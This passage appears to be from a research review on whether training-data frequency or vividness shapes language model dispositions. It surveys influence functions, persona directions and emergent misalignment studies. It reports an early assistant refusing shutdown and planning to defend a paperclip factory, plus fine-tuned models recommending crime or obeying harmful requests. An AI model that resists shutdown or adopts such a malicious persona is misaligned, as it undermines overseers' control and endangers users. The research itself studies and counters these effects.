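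This is weaker evidence against frequency than it may seem. The researchers measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, which are only a proxy for how often a name appears in the training text. They also studied how models respond to correction rather than whether models know the answer. However, stubbornness is closer to a disposition than recall is, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on how often a name appears.

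Even a direct count can be misleading. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested models in Arabic and English on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage. The models did best with names that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web corpus, and worse with rarer and more common ones. The paper also examines Arabic words with several meanings. If a name is also an everyday word, most of its occurrences don't refer to the person or place.

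*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracking named entities through training, gives two more reasons why frequency alone doesn't explain what a model learns. When a fact first appears in training may matter. How the text refers to entities also matters, since the model was more accurate about facts when the text used the entities' full names than when it used pronouns or descriptions.

Counting how often a fact appears can also miss text that helps a model recall the fact without mentioning it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models read plain statements of which city is the capital of which country. They recalled these better if they had earlier seen other facts in the form of requests, even when those earlier examples gave every country the wrong capital. Similarly, in the experiment with Ducky, the rubber-duck character, the model showed Ducky's second trait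 only after training on the first.

### Political opinions

Opinions have no right answer, so researchers compare the balance of views in the text with the balance in the model's answers. Simpler preferences may follow frequency too. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training, scored single words. All ten tended to give higher scores to more common English words when the prompt was about the "best" thing, and seven did when it was about the "worst". This might be because positive words are more common in English. After adjusting for that, the paper found the pattern in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

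In an early study of political opinions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured how far their answers were from the public's. This gap doesn't show where a model's opinions came from.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compares language models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with public opinion surveys and with the views expressed in training data. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed. For each case, the researchers searched five corpora by keyword and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. They also asked eight models for their views, 30 times per case.

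The clearest results are for two Olmo models, because their training corpus, Dolma, is public. The models' opinions correlated with those in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with those of the surveyed public. But six of the eight models tested correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. Large web corpora lean in similar directions, so a correlation with one of them doesn't show that a model learned its views from it. Llama 3 70B, which rated the opinions in the documents, was also one of the eight models. If it tended to rate ambiguous documents as agreeing with its own opinions, the text would look more like the models than it is. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of 80 documents, which is decent but doesn't rule out this bias.

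Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, report a stronger relationship. They sampled the training data of three model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. The ratio was 1.7 to 1 in Olmo 3's midtraining data and 6.3 to 1 in its example conversations. They also scored each dataset on eight issues, such as migration and welfare:

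stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy, and O is the number that oppose it. The models' stances came from their responses to many wordings of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88.

Each of these correlations rests on just eight issues, so the margins of error are wide. For the base Olmo 3 model and its pretraining data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96, which makes it hard to link a model to its own dataset rather than the others. But Olmo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training, so its opinions did not all come from the example conversations used there.

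On average, only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side. The models' opinions followed the balance of views in those documents, much as the argument about conditional frequency would predict.

A high correlation between the text and a model's answers doesn't show that the answers match the proportions in the text. Suppose 60% of documents support one policy, 55% a second and 40% a third. One model's answers might support the policies at exactly those rates, while another's might support them 80%, 65% and 20% of the time. Both sets of answers would correlate perfectly with the text, but the second would over-represent the majority view on each policy. A high correlation is therefore compatible with a large salience effect, as long as the effect is similar across issues.

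Nadkarni and colleagues changed a tendency by changing a count, which the political studies did not do. Language models are often better at working out who "he" or "she" refers to when the pronoun fits a stereotype. In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," a biased model may wrongly pick the designer because it associates developers with men. The researchers found professions for which the two Olmo 2 models had such a bias, switched the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, and repeated a short stretch of training. The bias shrank in both models, for male and female stereotypes alike.

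The edit changed how often each pronoun appeared near each profession but left the rest of each document and its place in training the same, so vividness or late exposure is unlikely to explain the result. Among studies that compare counts with behaviour, this is probably the best evidence that frequency shapes a tendency as well as knowledge, though choosing a pronoun is very different from deciding whether to deceive someone.

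### People write about the unusual

Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would have a distorted picture of the world. In text, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, a term that *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) credits to Gordon and Van Durme (2013).

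Kamath and colleagues studied the effect in models that handle both images and text. Someone who captions a photo of a cat and a dog rarely says which one is on the left, because readers seldom care. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions in one huge dataset describe where things are in relation to each other. Models trained on such captions did badly at spatial questions. Larger models did not fix the problem, and neither did adding more captions or captions translated from other languages, which had the same omissions. Asking people to write captions with the missing details helped.

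Writing about AI probably has a similar bias. People rarely write about a chatbot that answers a question honestly, but one that threatens an engineer gets articles, podcasts and responses to them. If this bias exists, a model that gave every document equal weight could still learn a lot about blackmail, because many documents would describe it.

Reporting bias doesn't always affect a model's behaviour. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", yet models that handle images and text do well on the colours of objects, because they can learn about yellow from other yellow things. Transcripts of real conversations with chatbots may have less of this bias, since they include exchanges that nobody would bother to write about.

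### What to count for a disposition

Anyone studying deception the way Christoph and colleagues studied facts would first have to decide which passages to count, such as stories in which an AI lies, stories in which anyone lies, or essays warning that AI will lie. Searching for words is unreliable even for simpler things. Kamath and colleagues found number words and similar terms in 8.8% of the captions in their largest dataset, but estimate that only 1.7% counted something visible in the picture. Human labelling can also be unreliable. When Ceron and colleagues had two people label documents by their stance on policy issues, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for financial policy. It seems at least as hard to agree on whether a fictional robot is being deceptive or merely tactful.

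Document counts should also affect facts and dispositions differently. Twice as many documents saying that Paris is the capital of France should help a model learn it, because few documents say otherwise. For dispositions, there is plenty of text on both sides. If a corpus doubles in size and the numbers of honest and dishonest AIs both double, the balance stays the same. A count of dishonest AIs alone would make the larger corpus look more dangerous, although the best prediction of how the next AI will behave is the same in both. The formula for political stance also measures balance, so ten documents in favour and five against give a score of 0.33, as do 10,000 in favour and 5,000 against.

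## Tracing outputs to training documents with influence functions

To count passages, a researcher has to decide beforehand which ones matter. With influence functions, the researcher instead picks something a model wrote, such as a plea not to be shut down, and computes a score for each training document. The score estimates how much more likely that output would become if the training data contained one more copy of the document. It is hard to tell from these scores whether a few striking documents outweigh many dull ones.

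### From a deleted document to a formula

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. This leave-one-out test is impractical for a large corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched a corpus of 365 million passages, and testing them all this way would have taken one training run per passage. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of deleting a document. They were developed in statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

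Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Now give one document, z, a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

An extra weight of 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and −1/N amounts to deleting it. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so the new parameters θ(ε) satisfy

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

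Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. The last step goes from parameters to behaviour. Let f be the log-probability of the output under study, which researchers call the query. By the chain rule,

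influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing by N gives the estimated change in log-probability from one extra copy of z. One gradient describes how training on the document would change the parameters, and the other describes which parameter changes would make the output more likely. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, on which some parameter changes would raise the loss sharply and others hardly at all.

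### A model with two parameters

The imaginary corpus from the discussion of conditional frequency had 900 stories, 720 of which showed the AI misbehaving, and 100 assistant transcripts, 5 of which did. Suppose a model with two parameters, s and t, is trained on this corpus. Its log-odds of misbehaviour are s in a story and s + t in a transcript, so t is the adjustment for transcripts. After training, the model gives misbehaviour a probability of 80% in stories and 5% in transcripts.

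The query is misbehaviour in a transcript. Raising either parameter makes it more likely, and its gradient is (0.95, 0.95).

| Passage | Number | Gradient of its loss (s, t) | Score without the Hessian | Estimated effect of one extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, AI misbehaves | 720 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.19 | 0 |
| Story, AI behaves | 180 | (0.8, 0) | −0.76 | 0 |
| Transcript, AI misbehaves | 5 | (−0.95, −0.95) | 1.805 | 0.19 |
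| Transcript, AI behaves | 95 | (0.05, 0.05) | −0.095 | −0.01 |

Without the Hessian, each story about a misbehaving AI gets a positive influence score for misbehaviour in transcripts, because both kinds of passage depend on s. But retraining the model with another such story would raise s slightly and lower t by the same amount, so the prediction for transcripts would stay at 5%. The Hessian, whose rows are (0.14875, 0.00475) and (0.00475, 0.00475), accounts for this trade-off. Multiplying its inverse by the query's gradient gives (0, 200), so a story, whose gradient is nonzero only for s, scores zero.

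A misbehaving transcript scores 0.95 × 200 = 190, or 0.19 after dividing by the 1,000 passages. This is close to the actual increase in log-probability, since one more such transcript would make the rate 6 in 101 and raise the log-probability by 0.17.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, whereas developers stop training language models well before that. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have directions of negative curvature, where the formula breaks down. Researchers therefore use a related matrix that never has negative curvature, the Gauss–Newton matrix G, and add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping:

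influence ≈ −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set the damping term λ in each layer of their models to a tenth of the average curvature. Applying the same rule to the two-parameter model cuts the estimated effect of a misbehaving transcript from 0.19 to 0.075 and raises that of each story about a misbehaving AI from zero to 0.0008.

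Damping also changes what the scores mean. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped formula approximates a small adjustment to the finished model rather than retraining from scratch. The adjustment makes the model fit z better, while a penalty keeps its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. A document that helped build an ability early in training could therefore get a low score.

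The main methods differ in what they use in place of the Hessian:

| Method | Substitute for the Hessian |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None; it compares the two gradients directly |
| TrackStar | Statistics on how compressed gradients vary across training documents and queries |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer |
| EK-FAC | The directions found by K-FAC, with the curvature along each measured again |

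K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the layer's inputs and an error signal passed back from the output. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and error signals vary independently, so it can describe each with its own matrix. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, K-FAC stores 32 million numbers instead of 256 trillion.

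TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers by random projection and corrects for curvature. It then scales every gradient to the same length, so only the directions matter.

### How concentrated the influence is

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They scored 512-token passages against queries ranging from a sentence about inflation to an assistant's refusal to be shut down. In a scan of more than 5 million passages, the highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very high values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For three of the queries, including the shutdown query, the fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

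Even so, no single passage dominated. For eight queries that the team plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 1 means another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7, which is far too little to account for a long and specific answer. The researchers conclude the model learned these outputs from many passages together, though they scanned only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed some higher scores. In the smallest model, however, a post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57 for a joke answer in which Justin Bieber runs Canada and makes Nickelback the official government band.

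For famous quotations, the top passages always contained the quotation. A copy of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 on the query that quoted it, but the top passage for the first line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. One possible reason is that the web already has so many copies of the line that one more changes little. Each document can therefore have a low score even if all of them together have a large effect.

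### Why a heavy tail fits both hypotheses

The heavy tail, in which a few documents count for much more than their share, can arise without salience. The two-parameter model has an even more extreme distribution, yet its predictions match the frequencies in its data exactly. Five of its 1,000 passages, or 0.5%, account for all the positive influence on misbehaviour in transcripts. Most of the passages score zero because they are about something else.

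Each of the five transcripts has 19 times as much influence as a transcript in which the AI behaves well, because the model assigned it a much lower probability. But there are 19 times as many well-behaved transcripts, so the two groups cancel out, as the lies and honest answers did in the earlier calculation. Grosse and colleagues looked only at passages with positive influence. A researcher who did that here would find the five transcripts and miss the ninety-five that offset them.

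If vivid passages influenced a model more than dull ones, they would also get the highest influence scores and produce a heavy tail. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare passages that are equally relevant to the query and equally surprising to the model but differ in vividness.

Grosse and colleagues tested word order in this way. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored many versions of it as if each were a training passage. In the query, the office was the prompt and the name was the completion. Reworded versions kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translated English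 into Mandarin, one set of sentence pairs scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, only slightly more than the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

Counting the documents that mention both names would ignore which name comes first. If the influence scores are right, such counts include many documents that have little effect on the model's answer to a given question. The same procedure could score a lurid and a flat account of the same event, which would test the effect of vividness much better than the shape of a curve does.

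### Where role-play comes from

Three of the queries in the 2023 study came from an early Anthropic assistant that sometimes talked like a misaligned AI. In one, it refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In another, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend its factory against attempts to stop it. In the third, it described its goals as becoming superintelligent and acquiring resources.

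For the shutdown query, the top passages in the largest model were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, many of which wanted to survive. The first was a scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL asks why the crew has to leave. Another was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and did not involve AI. For the other two queries, nearly all the top passages were articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI, and many of those for the paperclip query discussed the paperclip scenario. The researchers found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences and concluded that the model was imitating descriptions and examples of such behaviour at a fairly abstract level.

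These results fit relevance better than vividness as an explanation. Emotional fiction ranked highly for an emotional plea, while essays, some of them quite dry, ranked highly for a list of strategic steps. If vividness were the main factor, the thrillers should have ranked highly for all three queries. But three queries are very few, and the researchers did not compare vivid and dull passages on the same subject.

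The scores also come from pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the answers. They are evidence about why a model could give such an answer before post-training, but they do not show why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, with reasoning questions, such as the slope of a line through two points. Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 questions of each kind. The researchers then scored 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data for their influence on the answers.

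The team then looked for each question's answer in its 500 highest-scoring documents. For the smaller model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger one, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found a step of the answer in lower-ranked documents, so the answers to reasoning questions were not simply absent from the data.

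Documents that showed the method ranked highly instead. For the larger model, every slope question had at least one document among its top 100 that gave the procedure in code or mathematics. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. A single document usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

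A disposition seems more like a procedure than a fact, because it also has to carry over to new situations. If the analogy holds, a model's honesty would come from thousands of documents that each contribute very little, which would favour frequency over salience. But this is only an analogy, and one of the study's own results complicates it. In the larger model, the top documents held a somewhat bigger share of the positive influence on reasoning than on facts. Ruis and colleagues think this may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated reasoning question was irrelevant to it. They also scored only 2.5 billion tokens, so the sample could easily have missed a rare but influential document.

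### Documents that state a fact may not be the ones that matter

The sentences that most influence a model's answer about a fact do not always state that fact. Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 facts on a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the finished model one more training step on a single document and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52% on average. The ten sentences that the influence method TrackStar ranked highest for each fact, out of 19.6 million, raised it by 0.90%. For half the facts, none of these ten sentences stated the fact.

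The gap was wider when the search covered the model's whole training corpus. An ordinary keyword search ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on the keyword search's passages raised the fact's probability by 0.83%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar's passages.

Many of the influential passages seem to have affected the model's guesses. For example, the model correctly used "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died. The most influential passage was about a different man, a political scientist in California named Alemayehu Mariam, but it could strengthen a link between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. A model can also learn to expect "English" as the answer to questions about a language.

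For facts that appear at least 10,000 times in the corpus, fewer of the top passages stated the fact or named the people and things in it than for less common facts. The researchers suggest that the model learned these facts early, so by the end of training the passages that state them produce almost no gradient. This complicates comparisons between frequency and salience. Once a model predicts something well, each further example gets a low score, even if the examples together mattered a great deal. Scores from a finished model are therefore biased towards text that the model still predicts poorly.

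### Do the scores find the right documents?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 harmless ones. The share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone had almost no effect, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. But when the researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on a harmful answer, the top one was harmful no more than 7.3% of the time with any influence method. Comparing the model's internal activations on each training example with those on the harmful answer put a harmful example first 97.7% of the time.

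With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the influence methods were right at least 92.5% of the time. They matched simple arithmetic problems to training examples of the same type 98% to 99% of the time, but matched emotions only 27% to 33% of the time.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that if the damping term λ is much larger than the curvature, the inverse of the damped Hessian is close to a constant and the method reduces to comparing gradients. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian often gave similar results. The second is that fine-tuning may not settle at a minimum. The third is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance. This objection is weak, however, because influence scores depend on the direction of the change as well as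 its size.

The study raises serious concerns about using influence functions for fine-tuning, but weaker ones about the results above, because it used small datasets, trained only a small set of added parameters, and did not test EK-FAC or TrackStar.

A more direct test for pretraining came in November 2026. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as the use of "himself" and similar words, and sorted the sentences of a corpus by whether they had it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. For each test question that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences had the property. The largest of these models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

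| Property | Most influential sentences that had it, with the best method |
|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| A specific fact, in general text | 35% |
| A specific fact, in Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Many top-ranked sentences that lacked the target feature were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself" rather than "herself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. The scores are informative, but a researcher who reads ten top documents should expect several to lack the target feature.

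The method would be harder to use in practice. The percentages come from subtracting each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, and someone investigating a real output may have no matching wrong answer. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone was not enough for "himself" and "anymore", whereas a keyword search found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time. The ranking also depends on the software. In a small comparison, rankings from EK-FAC as Grosse's team applied it correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from the faster versions in this study. Each model was trained only once, so nobody knows how much of the result is due to chance.

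Another difficulty with facts was that removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, which left 52 usable facts in general text and 261 in Wikipedia. If a model can often learn a fact without the sentences that state it, no score could identify a single source for that fact. Dispositions probably have even more scattered sources.

The same problem appears when documents are deleted to reduce a tendency rather than to change a single answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general ability to predict text. The document scores combined the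 influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and of odd tokens in harmless text. When the team instead discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of individual tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

A whole document can therefore be the wrong unit. Matlin and colleagues also warn that scores for single documents do not add up to the effect of changing many at once. This is a problem for both hypotheses, because share is a property of a group of documents, and testing whether one vivid story outweighs a hundred dull ones means comparing a single document with a group.

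### What normalization removes

TrackStar's last step normalizes each gradient by dividing it by its own length. In the two-parameter model, transcripts with and without misbehaviour have gradients pointing in exactly opposite directions, so their normalized scores are 1 and −1. Normalization removes the 19-fold difference in magnitude between them, which came entirely from surprise. A normalized ranking can therefore neither confirm nor refute the idea that surprising text has extra effect. It measures whether a document moves the model in the right direction, which is closer to relevance.

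One reason to normalize gradients is that a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long documents tend to have large ones. When Chang and colleagues searched the full corpus without normalizing, they often got long, irrelevant passages, and a training step on the top results raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04%. Normalization alone brought the increase to 1.95%. A large gradient was a poor sign that a passage would affect a particular prediction. This is some evidence against the idea that large updates have large lasting effects, but these passages had large gradients partly because they were long, and a short, shocking passage might be different.

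Normalization also creates a bias towards very short texts. Of the top sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found for the Wikipedia facts, 22% had no finite verb. One was just "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a text that short, much of the gradient comes from a single name.

Whether a study bears on salience can therefore depend on whether it divides influence scores by gradient size, a detail that is easy to miss. Ruis and colleagues used undivided scores to measure how concentrated influence was, but divided them before reading the top documents. Their concentration figures thus include any effect of large gradients, while their descriptions of influential documents largely exclude it.

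The scores from Grosse and colleagues are better suited to a test of surprise, because they are unnormalized and every passage has 512 tokens. But in their smallest model, one of the influential passages for the paperclip plan was just the word "paper" repeated. It scored 0.91, about twelve times as much as an article on the dangers of self-aware AI scored in the largest model. The repeated word is not vivid, and it stops being surprising after the first few repetitions, so a high unnormalized score is not by itself evidence of salience.

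## Tracing character traits to training data

An influence score estimates how much a training document changed the likelihood of one output. A trait such as cruelty or flattery appears in many outputs, which may have few words in common. If a researcher uses one of these outputs as the query, documents that made it more likely for any reason can score highly, even if the trait had little to do with it.

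In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and extreme opinions and asked it how to get revenge on someone. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the researchers scored the training examples for their influence on this answer and grouped them by theme, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Examples about law may well have made the answer more likely, since it contains legal words, but they don't explain why the answer was cruel.

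Averaging over many cruel answers only partly solves this, because the answers also share English grammar and punctuation. One remedy is to subtract whatever they have in common with harmless answers. Another is to replace the answer with a measurement taken inside the model.

### Emergent misalignment

To trace a trait, researchers need a model that has clearly acquired one. Many use emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests, the example described earlier. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten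 quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Emergent misalignment varies a lot from one test question to another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The effect therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned.

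Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the bad advice. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. The subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if vividness drove the effect. However, models trained on the obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned, so the small difference may come from the scoring.

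Another test mixed good answers with bad ones, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but for code it took three quarters. Because the total was fixed, the share of bad answers and the number the model saw rose together, so this test can't separate their effects.

### Persona directions

Wang and colleagues use a version of the character account to explain why a model fine-tuned on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank. In their view, fine-tuning gives more weight to a malicious character the model learned in pretraining, so the model also takes on that character's other habits.

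Their evidence comes from inside the model. As a model reads, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A persona direction is a pattern in these numbers that tracks a character trait. A common way to find one is to collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, and subtract the averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation with its opposite)

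Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Researchers call this steering and use it to test whether the direction affects behaviour or is only correlated with it.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a trait in advance. This second network breaks a model's activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the model was fine-tuned on bad data and also changed the model's behaviour when used to steer it. The strongest feature responds in web text mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm.

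The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment. So a small share of bad text can change a model internally before its answers visibly change.

### Scoring examples against a trait

In the influence formula, f was the log-probability of an output. Kowal and colleagues replace it with

f = v · a(x)

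where a(x) is the model's activation on a test text and v is a persona direction. The score then estimates how much a training example would strengthen the trait inside the model, whatever words the model used. For the revenge question, the top themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence came from the extreme opinions.

The researchers tested the method, which they call Concept Influence, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at the top and trained again. Another model then rated how evil the answers were. In every dataset, removing the top examples lowered the rating substantially, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence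 scores.

Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. Kowal and colleagues report that for insecure code, the score rose from roughly 1% to around 10%. This increase may not mean that a small minority of examples outweighs the rest. Half of the full dataset was harmless, so a perfect ranking would raise the share of bad examples from 50% to 100% in the top 20%, and the model could become more evil even if every bad example had the same effect.

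Kowal and colleagues also show that two faster methods are approximations of theirs. The fastest drops the Hessian and all the gradients and measures only how strongly each training text activates the persona direction. It scored 1,000 examples in about a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the full method. It worked well for opinions and medical advice, but on the mathematics data it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Wrong sums do not strongly activate the persona direction for evil, but training on them can still strengthen that trait, so how strongly a text displays a trait is an unreliable guide to its effect in training.

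The effect was smaller on real data. The team fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. The model's evil score rose only from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the team used just the 5% of conversations that the fastest method ranked as safest, the score was 0.8, and the model improved just as much at following instructions.

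### Some bad advice counts for more

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some bad examples affect a model more than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and scored each example for its influence on misaligned answers. They compared better and worse answers to the same question to cancel out what all answers share. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, averaging the results over twelve runs. They repeated the main tests with advice about cars and education.

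| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth a safety classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The examples clearly differ, but without the most influential fifth of them, the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

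Training on only the most influential 1% of examples, about 59 of them, repeated to match the usual amount of training, reproduced most of the misalignment, while training on the bottom 1% caused barely any. The team also sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less. The groups in between mostly fell in order, so influence was graded rather than confined to a few examples. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned the task itself, which was to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth did so a little under 80% of the time, instead of 95%.

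A random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than all 5,900. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 good ones produced none. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and graders differed, but it suggests that in fine-tuning the share of bad examples matters much more than their number. Wang and colleagues also found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by 6,000 insecure ones, although the secure examples had the advantage of coming last.

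The influential examples are not sensational. The ten highest-ranked include advice that a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer should spend six months watching home renovation programmes, and that someone with a career gap should claim to have been working undercover for an intelligence agency. Some of the lowest-ranked examples are nearly reasonable, such as advice that an engineer with 14 years of experience should take a beginners' course, or that someone should practise sales pitches on friends.

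Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An example's loss, or surprise, predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it, which is direct evidence against surprise as the explanation, at least among examples of one kind.

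Clearly wrong advice ranked highest here, whereas Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because subtly wrong advice can still be dangerous, while much of the low-ranked career advice is merely unhelpful.

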